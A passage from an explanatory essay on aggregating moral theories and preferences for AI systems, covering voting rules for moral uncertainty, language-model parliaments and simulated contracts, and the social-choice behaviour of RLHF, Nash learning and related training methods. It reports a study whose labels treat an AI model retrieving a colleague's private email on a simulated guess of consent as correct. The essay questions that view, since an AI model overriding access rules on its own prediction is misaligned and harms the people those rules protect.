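| Compromise | Do nothing, so the trolley hits X people | −X | 0 |
| Compromise | Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Compromise | Push a large man in front of it | −1 | −4 |
| Doomsday | The two classic acts, plus one that harms a great many people | −300 for the extra act | −10 for the extra act |

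In the classic trolley problem, Nash voting ignored the stakes. The theory with more weight prevailed whether the trolley threatened two people or ten, because neither network gained anything by saving votes. Nash voting became somewhat sensitive to stakes when each run had two problems with a single vote budget, and the number of people in the second was hidden during the first. The networks then saved votes if the first problem had low stakes.

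Nash voting also almost always missed the compromise. If each theory has a budget of 1 and utilitarianism, with a weight of 0.51, spends its whole budget on pushing the man, pushing leads by 0.51. The other theory can close that gap by at most 0.49, however it divides its votes. The hospital case has the same structure, so Nash voting would choose A or C, depending on which camp was larger, and never the compromise B. Compromises occasionally appeared when the networks trained without knowing which theory they were facing, because they could no longer counter its votes exactly.

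Variance voting responded to stakes and found the compromise when the theories' weights were fairly close. In a simplified version of the classic trolley problem, the agent chooses once whether to divert the trolley. With X people in the trolley's path, utilitarianism's scores for the two acts differ by X − 1 and have a standard deviation of about 2.6, while the duty-based theory's scores always differ by 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.5. The agent therefore diverts the trolley from ten people if utilitarianism's weight is above 0.37, but from two people only if it is above 0.84.

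The doomsday problem adds an act that is the worst one on both theories. Under variance voting the agent never chose it, but adding it made the agent stand by in many cases where it would otherwise have diverted the trolley. In the simplified calculation, the weight utilitarianism needs for the agent to save ten people rises from 0.37 to 0.78, because the score of −300 inflates utilitarianism's σ far more than the other theory's. The proposal to inject rats weakened the all-animals view in the same way. Nash voting was unaffected. A programmer could delete the doomsday act as a dominated option, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that it would no longer be dominated if a third theory, even one with a tiny weight, favoured doomsday.

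### Agents that don't settle

Another grid let the agent push the man only after lying to a guard. Lying without pushing makes no sense on either theory, because it breaks a duty and saves nobody. Yet an agent trained by a standard method often did that. The method calculated each theory's votes as if that theory alone would choose the next action, so utilitarianism's votes supported the lie on the assumption that a push would follow, but the agent then didn't push. Ecoffet and Lehman nearly eliminated the problem by calculating the votes as if the joint policy would choose the next action too.

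Nash voting often failed to settle on stable behaviour, and it was completely unstable when the agent faced two compromise problems in a row. Variance voting was steadier, but it can never settle in one specially constructed case. In that case, two theories with equal weight favour opposite first moves. Each move leads to later choices that raise the variance of the theory favouring it, which weakens that theory's vote. The agent therefore switches to the other move, and back. Taking each move half the time would be stable.

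They are nonetheless wary of lotteries for an agent that acts often. Suppose a theory with 0.1% of the weight favours shutting down the internet forever, and the agent draws a theory at random at every step. Within 1,000 steps, the agent has a 63% chance of shutting it down. Drawing once before deployment would help less than it seems to, because many teams may deploy agents and each may draw again whenever its weights change.

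These experiments are good at exposing how the rules fail, but they give little idea of how an agent would do in a hospital. They used tiny worlds with two theories and scores written by hand. Each plot shows a single training run, and where training was unstable, the plot that looked most representative was chosen. The networks were trained on many different weights, which would be useful in practice because a designer could enter new survey results without retraining the agent.

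### Weights that depend on the situation

A survey fixes each party's weight in advance, but a theory may be easier to apply well in some situations than in others. Szabo and Modgil therefore adjust the weights separately for each option. They give theory i a reliability factor gᵢ(x), above 0 and at most 1, for judging option x in the current circumstances. The new weight is

pᵢ(x) = α × gᵢ(x) × pᵢ

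where α makes the weights for that option add up to 1. With several factors, such as limited computing power and the novelty of the situation, the formula multiplies them all. A more cautious version uses the smallest of the factors and the original weight instead of their product.

In the earlier firefighting robot example, utilitarianism has a weight of 0.6 and favours saving the insulin, while a rule-based view has a weight of 0.4 and favours saving the patient. Utilitarianism's factor for the unreliable insulin forecast is 0.1. For the insulin option, the product version lowers utilitarianism's weight to about 0.13 and raises the rule-based view's to about 0.87, while the cautious version changes them to 0.2 and 0.8. The weights for the patient option stay the same.

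The utilitarian score for the insulin is 1, the rule-based score for the patient is 3, and the other two scores are 0. The robot saves the patient both under the cautious version, by 1.2 to 0.2, and with the original weights, by 1.2 to 0.6. The adjustment would change the decision if the rule-based score for the patient were 1. In that case, the product version would switch from the insulin to the patient once utilitarianism's factor fell below about 0.44. Szabo and Modgil stipulate the factor, but a designer would have to estimate it.

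Because a theory's weight can differ between options, an option can win even though every theory ranks another higher. In a second example, the insulin scores 1 and the patient 0 under one form of utilitarianism, and they score 4 and 3 under another. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for both options, the insulin would win by 2.2 to 1.2. But the second theory's rule for the patient option is simple enough for even a weak computer to apply reliably, so the theory's weight for that option rises to 0.87. This raises the patient's total to 2.61, and the robot abandons the insulin. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they don't consider it a fault.

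A more basic problem is that the verdict now depends on where zero falls on each theory's scale. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's scores doesn't change its moral view, but it makes the insulin win 1 to 0. An ordinary weighted sum avoids this because it uses the same weights for every option.

In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) have stakeholders rank the moral theories, with ties allowed, instead of giving them numerical weights. A planning program then checks each plan's possible outcomes for ones that someone could reasonably regret, because another action would have avoided violating a theory and was already less likely to violate it when the choice was made. The program picks the plan with the lowest probability of such regret.

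Kolker and colleagues' test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla's house. If he waits two hours for a delivery, he has a 16% chance of surviving. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live and a 25% chance that she dies. Because the moral theories are ranked, stakeholders don't have to invent numbers, but a ranking can change only when theories swap places or tie. A gradual shift in opinion would therefore have no effect at first and might then change the plan abruptly. Kolker and colleagues also exclude lotteries, partly because they think randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions.

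### Language models as delegates

Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, proposed a "moral council" of software avatars, one for each stakeholder. In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana and can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell both the parents and the police. The family, the manufacturer and the law supply rules, and a program works out which sets of arguments can be defended against the rest. One set supports calling the police and another opposes it. To choose between them, the program needs a ranking of values, which in this example puts legality first, and a method of comparing sets of values. One method selects the set that supports calling the police, while another accepts either set, so whoever supplies the ranking and the method has to settle the hardest part of the disagreement.

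Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, proposed building Newberry and Ord's parliament out of language models. Each delegate has three parts:

- A generator writes an answer that suits the delegate's theory.
- A modifier rewrites the other delegates' answers to suit its theory better while keeping them acceptable to the rest.
- An evaluator scores every finished answer from 0 to 1.

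In an invented example, twenty people on a desert island have to share a little food. The duty-based delegate proposes equal shares, the utilitarian delegate proposes giving more to the most productive, and the virtue ethics delegate proposes giving the food to the weakest. After two rounds of rewriting, one answer gives everybody some food, puts those in need first and uses what is left to reward work. The rewriting is a concrete way to find compromises that nobody listed at the start. The delegates are supposed to believe that proportional chances voting will decide, but the procedure picks the answer with the highest weighted sum of scores.

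The researchers tested only the evaluators. Three chatbots, Claude, Bard and ChatGPT, saw 40 answers with human scores for three moral theories and then scored 20 new answers. Their total squared errors were 2.98, 3.39 and 3.78, respectively. When the same chatbots saw no examples and gave each answer one overall moral score, the totals were 4.60, 12.23 and 10.6. This is weak evidence for a parliament, because the comparison changes both the use of examples and the number of scores per answer, and a single score can't match three different human scores.

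Even the better results imply a typical error of 0.22 to 0.25 for each score. In the hospital case with *p* at 0.6, B beats A by only 0.1 under the weighted sum, so errors of that size could change which option wins. The human scores vary too. Two almost identical entries about keeping promises have virtue-ethics scores of 0.8 and 0.6.

Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, use a language model to train a simpler agent. The agent first learns a task, such as finding milk in a room full of crying babies. The language model then rates the possible moves under five ethical outlooks, and a program combines the ratings into a reward for further training. They report that their way of combining the ratings is more consistent than others.

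The fusion draws on Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining evidence from several sources. In its basic form, two sources that are each 70% confident in an action yield a combined confidence of about 84%, because agreement between independent sources counts as further evidence. That could suit one agent trying to find the truth, although here all five opinions come from a single language model and so may not be independent. It suits stakeholders less well, because two groups that each mildly prefer a policy don't together have a strong preference for it.

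### Simulating an agreement

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from the agreement that everyone affected would reach with unlimited time and information. An AI can rarely work that out, so they suggest approximating it with methods of varying cost. The most expensive is to bring the people together to negotiate. An AI could also simulate the negotiation, or imagine what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The cheapest method is to follow a rule that stands in for past agreements. The AI should choose the method with the highest expected value of

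(product of everyone's gains) − (cost of the method)

The product is the unweighted Nash product, but subtracting a cost from it removes one of the Nash rule's main advantages, which is that its choices don't depend on the scale used for each party's scores. Doubling all of one party's scores doubles the product but leaves the cost the same. The AI might then choose a more expensive method even though only the scale had changed.

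To test the idea, researchers gave four language models 240 cases about AI assistants. In the 120 hard cases, breaking a rule slightly would benefit everyone. For example, an assistant could save a project by retrieving one work email from a colleague's private archive. The colleague can't be reached but would share in the rewards. In the 120 easy cases, breaking the rule would do serious harm for little benefit, as when an assistant opens confidential genetic data to fill in a date in a footnote.

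The models did well on the easy cases with every prompt. Prompting them to apply the most obvious rule produced short answers but low accuracy on the hard cases. Prompting them to simulate a negotiation produced the longest answers and nearly perfect accuracy on both easy and hard cases. Prompting them to choose between the two methods, based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake, produced results in between. Asking only for a yes or no took the least computation and was still reasonably accurate, though less so on the hard cases. The prompt to choose a method helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most, so stronger models may need that guidance less.

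These scores measure agreement with the researchers' own labels, which marked breaking the rule as correct in every hard case and wrong in every easy one. The researchers based the labels on mutual benefit, which the negotiation prompt also told the models to maximise. The results therefore show that the models could follow this reasoning when told to, but not that the people in the stories would have agreed. A single model also represented all sides in one answer, and the prompts didn't ask for a Nash product.

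DeepSeek R1, one of the models, predicted that Chloe would probably consent. That is plausible, since the researchers wrote the story so that she would benefit. But a rule against searching colleagues' private files exists partly because people who want a file are poor judges of whether its owner would mind. If an AI can set the rule aside whenever its own simulation predicts consent, the rule no longer protects the owner from that poor judgment.

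### Do simulated delegates represent anyone?

Using separate models for the different sides creates another problem, because the format of their debate can affect the outcome. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports on more than 30,000 debates about everyday dilemmas among three leading models. When the models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 was the least likely to change its verdict. When they took turns, it was the most likely to conform, and the speaking order strongly affected its verdicts. Changing the models' general instructions didn't remove these patterns. A hospital using such delegates might get a different policy if the other camp's delegate spoke first, even with the same weights and scores.

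The instructions also have to specify what representing someone means. In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), a language model reads a profile of a voter and predicts a yes or no on a policy proposal. The same voter could be counted as a yes or a no depending on whether the prompt asks for a delegate, who follows the voter's own wishes, or a trustee, who looks after the voter's long-term interests.

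Other systems learn from people's actual choices, like the country models that voted in the Moral Machine test. Chandak and colleagues call this virtual democracy and cite prototypes for self-driving cars, kidney exchanges and food donations. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a publicly available platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of people. The paper notes that all representation leaves a "legitimacy gap", because someone else decides.

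A hospital could at least check whether its delegates vote as their constituents would, by giving a sample of the delegates' cases to the nurses, patients and relatives they represent and comparing the votes. The tests of automated parliaments and simulated negotiations compared the models' answers with scores or labels that people had assigned to the cases, not with the votes of the people the delegates would represent.

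## Which rule does training on human feedback apply?

Most developers train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* rather than writing in a voting or bargaining rule. They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model on the replies. The method has two steps, and both affect whose view prevails when those people disagree.

The developer starts by fitting a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer x a number r(x). The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, predicts that a judge will prefer x to y with probability

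1/(1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

The probability that a judge prefers x is 50% if the two rewards are equal and 73% if x's reward is higher by 1. Fitting means finding the rewards that make the judges' actual choices most probable. The formula gives each answer a single reward for all judges, so it treats their disagreements as random noise around a common opinion.

The developer then trains the language model to maximise

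(average reward of its answers) − β × (drift from the starting model)

The drift term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it started with. With a small β, training can move the probabilities further to increase reward. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but has the same optimum.

### The reward model ranks answers by Borda score

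Suppose the reward model can give every answer any reward it likes, and there are plenty of comparisons. Halpern and colleagues prove that it then ranks answers by their Borda score, which here means the chance that a random judge prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. If every alternative is equally likely to come up, the order is the same as under the Borda count. The proof has three steps:

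1. Raising r(x) improves the fit as long as x wins more often in the data than the formula predicts. At the best fit, x's predicted average win rate therefore equals its actual one, which is its Borda score.
2. The predicted win rate is the average of 1/(1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(z)))) over all the answers z. This is the same function of r(x) for every answer, and it always rises with r(x).
3. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

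Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the first step to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to score tournaments.

Suppose a hospital trains its assistant this way. Judges compare messages that follow policy A (the relatives get the diagnosis at once), B (the compromise) and C (nothing until the patient consents). If 60% of judges belong to the family-first camp and every judge follows their camp's ranking, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 40%. A gets the highest reward, as it did under the Borda count, because a choice between two messages doesn't show how strongly the judge prefers one.

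Real judges are less consistent, and their inconsistency carries some information about how strong their preferences are. Suppose each judge also follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with rewards five times the scores in the hospital's table. Judges then choose their favourite over B 82% of the time, and B over their worst option 97% of the time. B now wins 58% of its comparisons and A 55%, so B gets the highest reward. This holds whenever the family-first share *p* is between about 0.37 and 0.63, fairly close to the weighted sum's range of 0.3 to 0.7.

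Many developers collect several votes on each comparison and keep only the majority's choice before fitting, treating the rest as noise. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the reward model then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. In the example with inconsistent judges, A beats B by 50.2% to 49.8%, so training on majority labels ranks A first again.

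Majority labels are also the same for a 51–49 split as for a 99–1 split, so if everyone votes on every comparison, the ranking changes abruptly when a group's share passes 50%. With only five random judges per comparison, a group with a 51% share gets its preferred label about 52% of the time, and the abrupt change largely disappears.

### From 51% support to 98% of the answers

The optimisation step can turn a small majority into near certainty. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what happens with two answers. If a share *p* of the judges' choices favours A over C, the fitted rewards differ by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The best model under the drift penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β). If the starting model has no preference between the two, the odds of A are therefore

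(*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/β)

The model's odds of giving an answer are the population's odds of preferring it, raised to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. If 80% of people prefer A and β is 0.1, the odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, and the model gives A 99.9999% of the time.

A 51–49 split in favor of A has odds of about 1.04 to 1. When β is 0.1, the odds are raised to the 10th power and become about 1.49 to 1, so the model gives A 60% of the time. When β is 0.01, they are raised to the 100th power and become about 55 to 1, so the model gives A 98% of the time. If support for A rises from 49% to 51%, the chance that the model gives A rises from 40% to 60% when β is 0.1, and from 2% to 98% when β is 0.01.

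At an even split, the slope of this curve is 1/β. The outcome therefore changes continuously with *p*, but at the low end of the usual range for β, the curve is so steep that families would see a jump. If β were 1, the model would match the population's shares, as the weighted draw does.

Adding the compromise does not help much if the judges are consistent. With *p* at 0.6, a neutral starting model and β at 0.1, the model chooses A 93% of the time and B 6%.

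The starting model also has some influence, because its odds multiply the result. If it makes C nine times as likely as A and β is 0.1, A becomes the more likely answer only once its support passes 55.5%. All these figures describe the mathematical optimum, and stopping training early leaves the model closer to its starting point.

Exaggerating the majority's view makes sense when the minority has simply made mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that judges disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one widely used dataset, and that much of this disagreement is thought to be random error. If judges are trying to spot a wrong fact, exaggerating the majority's view removes some of the error, as taking a majority vote would. But the training formula exaggerates the majority's view in the same way when judges disagree about who should hear a diagnosis first, and this removes the smaller camp's view.

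### Restoring the minority's share

The drift penalty both encourages variety and keeps answers close to what the starting model would plausibly write. Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which gives variety its own weight, α, and uses β only for plausibility. With two answers and a neutral starting model, the trained model's odds of answering A are the population's odds raised to the power 1/α. An α of 1 therefore preserves a 51–49 split, and setting α equal to β gives standard training.

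They tested Soft Preference Learning on Mistral-7B, a small open language model, with β at 0.1. The usual way to get more varied answers is to make the choice of each word more random, which soon produces gibberish. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than this on all nine pairs of measures. It also made the model's answers to political statements more varied in stance but still coherent. With 128 attempts allowed, the model solved 58% of hard school mathematics problems, compared with 49% after standard training, because repeated attempts help more when they differ.

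When allowed only one attempt at easy problems from the same set, a model given standard training solved 34%, but one trained with Soft Preference Learning solved 24% with α just a tenth larger than β. That small increase does almost nothing for minorities, since a 51–49 split still becomes about 59–41. Slocum and colleagues found that the method worked best between standard training and full proportionality, and that quality declined when they increased variety further.

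A hospital could try to avoid this drawback by using the method only for contested moral questions, where accuracy at mathematics matters less. But someone would then have to decide which questions are contested, and the comparisons alone don't show whether judges disagree because their values differ or because some of them made mistakes.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) proposes replacing the Borda score with a *maximal lottery*, which chooses an answer at random using probabilities set by people's preferences. The probabilities are set so that, on average, people prefer an answer drawn from this lottery to one drawn from any other at least half the time. An answer that beats every other by majority vote is chosen with certainty. If the majorities form a cycle, as they did when three equal camps disagreed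 about phoning, writing and visiting, each answer in the cycle has some chance of being chosen, which in that case is a third.

Developers can approximate this with *Nash learning from human feedback*. The language model plays a game against versions of itself, earning a point when judges, or a program that predicts their choices, prefer its answer. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium. Despite the name, this is not Nash bargaining. It uses no disagreement point or product of gains, and a camp of 49% can get nothing.

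Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested both methods with a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, and 2,048 simulated comparisons of colours. Of every five simulated people, two preferred red, then green, then blue, and three preferred blue, then red, then green. Standard training made the model answer red almost every time, because red wins seven of the pairwise votes among five such people and blue wins six. Nash learning made it answer blue, which a majority put first. When the researchers removed green, standard training also produced blue. When the simulated preferences formed a three-way cycle, the model settled on one arbitrary colour after standard training, but gave each colour about a third of the time after Nash learning.

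Red is not obviously the wrong answer, because nobody ranks it last, while two people in five rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as the Borda rule's tendency to favour broadly acceptable answers, which its critics consider a bias towards bland ones. The switch when green was removed is harder to defend, since everyone ranks green below red.

However, a maximal lottery handles near-even splits badly, because a small change in support can greatly change the probabilities. With two answers, A's probability rises from 0 to 100% as its support goes from 49% to 51%. The probabilities can jump even when there is a cycle. If the camp that likes phoning best has exactly half the weight and the other two camps have a quarter each, phoning and visiting can get 50% each. Once the largest camp passes half, phoning gets 100%.

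In practice, Nash learning also has a drift penalty, which smooths the jump. With two answers, switching from C to A raises the model's chance of winning by *p* − 0.5, whatever its opponent does. If τ is the weight of the penalty and the starting model is neutral, the equilibrium odds of A are e^((*p* − 0.5)/τ). At 51% support, the model gives A 52.5% of the time when τ is 0.1 and 73% when τ is 0.01. The slope at an even split is 1/(4τ), a quarter of the slope under standard training when β equals τ. However, τ and β aren't directly comparable, because τ weighs drift against a win rate and β weighs it against a reward.

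*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) applies the idea without retraining the model. Its "Best-of-Nash" method samples several answers from the model, uses a program to predict which answer in each pair people would prefer, and returns an equilibrium lottery over the answers instead of the one with the highest reward.

### How much can people lose on average?

The main argument for Nash learning is a guarantee about average scores. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that people's scores run from 0 to 1 and that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with each gap in scores multiplied by a number k. When k is high, people nearly always choose the answer they score higher. A method's *distortion* is the highest average score any model could achieve divided by the average score the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest.

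Some loss is unavoidable. If each person makes a single comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k))

When k is 5, this is about 2.5, so for some populations the method achieves only 40% of the possible average. Higher values of k lower this percentage, because a person who always picks their favourite doesn't show how much they care.

When k is large, Nash learning comes as close to this limit as any method can, with a distortion of about k/2. With no cap on drift, standard training's distortion is at least about k and at most of the order of k². With a cap, standard training's distortion can grow exponentially with k, and it has no upper bound if the developer chooses the comparison pairs in certain ways. Nash learning keeps its guarantee under a cap, measured against the best model that is allowed to drift equally far.

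These are worst-case results, and Nash learning does worse than standard training in the hospital example. With inconsistent judges, *k* = 5 and *p* = 0.6, standard training gives the highest reward to B, whose average score is 0.7. A beats B in the majority vote by less than half a percentage point, but that is enough for the maximal lottery to pick A with certainty, and A's average score is 0.6. The guarantee also assumes that everyone's scores are comparable, which is the assumption that makes the weighted sum controversial.

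### Training for the worst-off group, or for a bargain

Some methods keep the groups' rewards separate. In *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list group-robust methods and methods based on Nash bargaining, and warn that the results depend strongly on which measure of welfare the developer chooses.

A group-robust method can train the model to maximize the lowest group's average score. In the hospital, the model then chooses B, which gives both camps 0.7, whatever their sizes. If only A and C are available, it tosses a fair coin, even if one camp has 99% of the people. A camp's growth from 49% to 51% therefore doesn't change the result, but a camp of one person has as much influence as a camp of a thousand. The method also needs all groups' scores to be in a common unit. If the developer multiplied party 2's scores by ten, the model would choose A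 over C ten times out of eleven.

Nash bargaining avoids that problem. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm that bargains between several reward functions at every training step. It chooses a weight for each reward so that

(the reward's weight) × (how fast the step improves that reward) ≈ 1

A reward that is improving slowly therefore gets a larger weight. This weight has the same form as the multiplier pᵢ/gᵢ from one large bargain over many decisions, except that here pᵢ is equal for every party and gᵢ is the gain from a single step. The disagreement point is the current model.

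The result therefore depends heavily on the starting model. If only A and C are available, any step that helps one camp hurts the other, so the model stays as it was. If B is also available and the starting model is neutral, both camps gain from moving towards B. The shares of the population don't enter the calculation, so a small shift in opinion has no effect. A developer could include them by replacing the 1 with each camp's weight.

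In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) reach a Nash solution in a different way. They study models that developers repeatedly retrain on selected samples of the models' own output. If the same reward function selects every sample, the model ends up producing only a narrow range of outputs. If one reward function is used with probability q and another is used the rest of the time, the model can settle on a mixture of the outputs that score highly under each. When the outputs that score highly under one score low under the other, the mixture's shares approach q and 1 − q. In the ideal case, this is the weighted Nash solution for two opposed options, and changing q by one percentage point changes each share by one percentage point.

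The proof assumes that outputs outside both rewards' highest-scoring regions keep shrinking as a share of the total. This shrinkage can eliminate a good compromise. Suppose A and C each make up nearly half the output, q is 0.5, and the rewards are five times the hospital's scores. B's small share then falls by more than half in each round, although both camps would prefer B to an even mix of A and C.

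The table compares what the methods do when people choose between A and C only and the starting model is neutral.

| Method | Chance of A at 49% support | Chance of A at 51% support |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, β = 0.1 | 40% | 60% |
| Standard training, β = 0.01 | 2% | 98% |
| Standard training on majority labels, if everyone votes | 0% | 100% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1 | 49% | 51% |
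| Maximal lottery | 0% | 100% |
| Nash learning with a drift penalty, τ = 0.1 | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Maximising the worst-off group's score | 50% | 50% |
| Nash bargaining at each training step | 50% | 50% |
| Retraining with alternating rewards, ideal case | 49% | 51% |

Developers can't deliberately protect a group unless they know it exists. Halpern and colleagues point out that if each judge makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split evenly between two groups with strong opposing preferences, because each answer wins half the time in both cases. Two comparisons per judge are enough to tell these populations apart, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. How long a judge takes to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel. Developers who want training to reflect a bargain between groups may therefore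 have to change how they collect feedback as well as how they train on it.

### Near-duplicates and ignored agreement

Language models produce many versions of the same answer, which can distort a Borda score. Suppose 40% of judges prefer A and 60% prefer C, so C wins. The developer then adds a clumsier paraphrase of A, which every judge ranks just below A. A now wins 70% of its comparisons, because it always beats the paraphrase, while C still wins only 60%. The paraphrase lowers the support A needs from a half to a third. Green had the same effect for red in the colour experiment. C would still win a majority vote here, because 60% of judges prefer it to both versions of A.

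In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that adding near-duplicate answers can substantially change the rewards learned in standard training. They propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. In a test on answers to a single prompt, with language models as judges, adding duplicates changed the rewards much less under the weighted version.

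The guarantee assumes that similar answers get similar verdicts. The example above breaks this assumption because every judge notices the clumsy wording. Even if A and its paraphrase share the weight of one answer, A still wins, because it has 40% support and needs only 37.5%. Developers also have to decide which answers count as similar. Exact copies don't affect maximal lotteries, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can.

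The Borda result depends on a reward model that can score each answer independently. A real reward model uses one set of parameters for all answers, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the model can rank answer y above answer x even though every judge prefers x.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a simple example of how this happens. Answers are points on a map, and a judge cares mainly about how far north an answer is and slightly about how far east. Answer X is far to the east, Y is in the centre, and Z is a tiny step north-west of Y. The judge prefers X to Z and Z to Y. Two of the three comparisons involve X, and both cover a long distance from west to east. If there is a limit on how steeply rewards can rise, the best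 fit uses nearly all of that slope to make rewards rise towards the east, so Y gets a higher reward than Z even though the judge prefers Z. Disagreements among several judges can limit the slope in the same way.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that using a more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem, which persists for polynomials of any fixed degree and for some simple neural networks with limits on their parameters. Changing the data can solve it in an idealised case. If the differences between paired answers point equally often in every direction and are all the same size, a reward that is a weighted sum of features respects unanimous preferences, under some further assumptions. But it can still contradict majority preferences, even when these form a consistent ranking. It is also unclear how a developer would collect real answers spaced this evenly.

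Their paper treats written principles, such as being helpful or avoiding toxic language, as the voters. One answer can rank higher on two principles much more easily than thousands of people can agree on it. If the reward model's scores don't reflect that shared ranking, it may give a higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic.

### Asking the public for principles

Some developers have asked the public what the principles should be. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They used Polis, an online platform that sorts voters into opinion groups by how they vote. They chose among the proposals using a score that multiplies together the share of people in each group who agree.

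This explicit aggregation rule resembles the unweighted Nash product, but it multiplies levels of agreement instead of gains. A proposal with 70% support in each of two groups scores 0.49, ahead of one with 90% in one group and 50% in the other, which scores 0.45. The size of the groups doesn't affect the score. The score changes smoothly with opinion, but a proposal is either included or excluded, so a few votes can decide the result for one near the cut-off.

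OpenAI took a less formal approach in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge model answers on contested topics, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Its staff then used their own judgement, rather than a fixed rule for combining opinions, to decide which of the suggested changes to adopt.

However a developer chooses the principles, someone still has to settle conflicts between them, a point Halpern and colleagues make about written constitutions in general. A public vote might approve both "respect the family's wishes" and "respect the patient's privacy" by large margins, but a hospital's AI assistant would still need a rule for deciding whether to send the diagnosis to the family.

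## Which compromises do people accept, and how steady are their views?

The arguments for each rule so far have rested on proofs and on philosophers' intuitions about invented examples. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested the intuitions of members of the public. Participants imagined advising a local health department on three proposals, which would benefit three equally large groups to different degrees, and picked the "best compromise". Depending on the version, the benefit was a shorter wait for an appointment, a shorter journey to it, a lower cost or a longer life.

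### The sum against the product

The experiment depended on cases where the weighted sum and the Nash product, which multiplies the groups' gains, recommend different proposals. In one set of scenarios, every gain was 1, 51 or 101 units, and the rules disagreed in only 162 of 19,657 scenarios. In the other set, gains could be any whole number from 1 to 101, and the rules disagreed about 17% of the time. One scenario from the first set concerned the cost of a medical visit:

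| Proposal | Group 1 saves | Group 2 saves | Group 3 saves | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum picks proposal two and the Nash product picks proposal three.

Each of four conditions had 102 participants. Some saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart, in which the sum's choice covers the largest area, or a three-dimensional chart, in which the Nash choice is the box with the largest volume, or both charts. These are the results for the first set:

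| Visual aid | Chose the Nash option | Chose the sum's option | Chose the third option | Chose the shared option when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |

The Nash option won easily in every condition (random guessing would give it 33%), and the second set showed the same preference. Oddly, support for it was highest with the area chart, which illustrates the sum. So the charts probably helped by making the numbers easier to read, rather than by steering people towards the rule they depicted. Without a chart, only 42% of answers matched the option that both rules favoured, which suggests many people found the bare numbers hard to follow.

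Moore and colleagues also gave the scenarios to language models of the time, describing the charts in words. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 chose the Nash option 83% to 93% of the time and never chose the option favored by the sum. But when the rules agreed, it chose their shared option only 40% of the time, or 65% when the prompt described the Nash calculation. Arithmetic wasn't the problem, because GPT-4 could do both calculations when asked directly for the largest area or volume.

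*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) later tested models as the parties to a compromise, with pairs of agents making decisions together. The agents gave less weight to their partner's preferences than human pairs did, and were more likely to compromise when it raised their own reward. The test used one model, Llama-3.3-70B, but a model that picks an even-handed compromise for strangers may not offer one when it is bargaining for itself.

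### What the experiment leaves open

If gains can only be 1, 51 or 101, the two rules can disagree outright only when one proposal gives every group 51 and the other gives two groups 101 and the third group 1. Anyone who prefers equal shares, or who won't leave a group with almost nothing, will choose the first proposal, which has the higher Nash product, even if they never calculate it.

Moore and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. When the Nash option differed from the one with the best result for the worst-off group, participants preferred the Nash option. They also preferred it to the option chosen by a modified sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. But at some penalty sizes, the modified sum and the Nash product chose the same option in every scenario analysed, so the experiment could not show which of the two better matches people's preferences. This is good evidence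 that people reject the plain sum in such cases, and weaker evidence that they favour the Nash product in particular.

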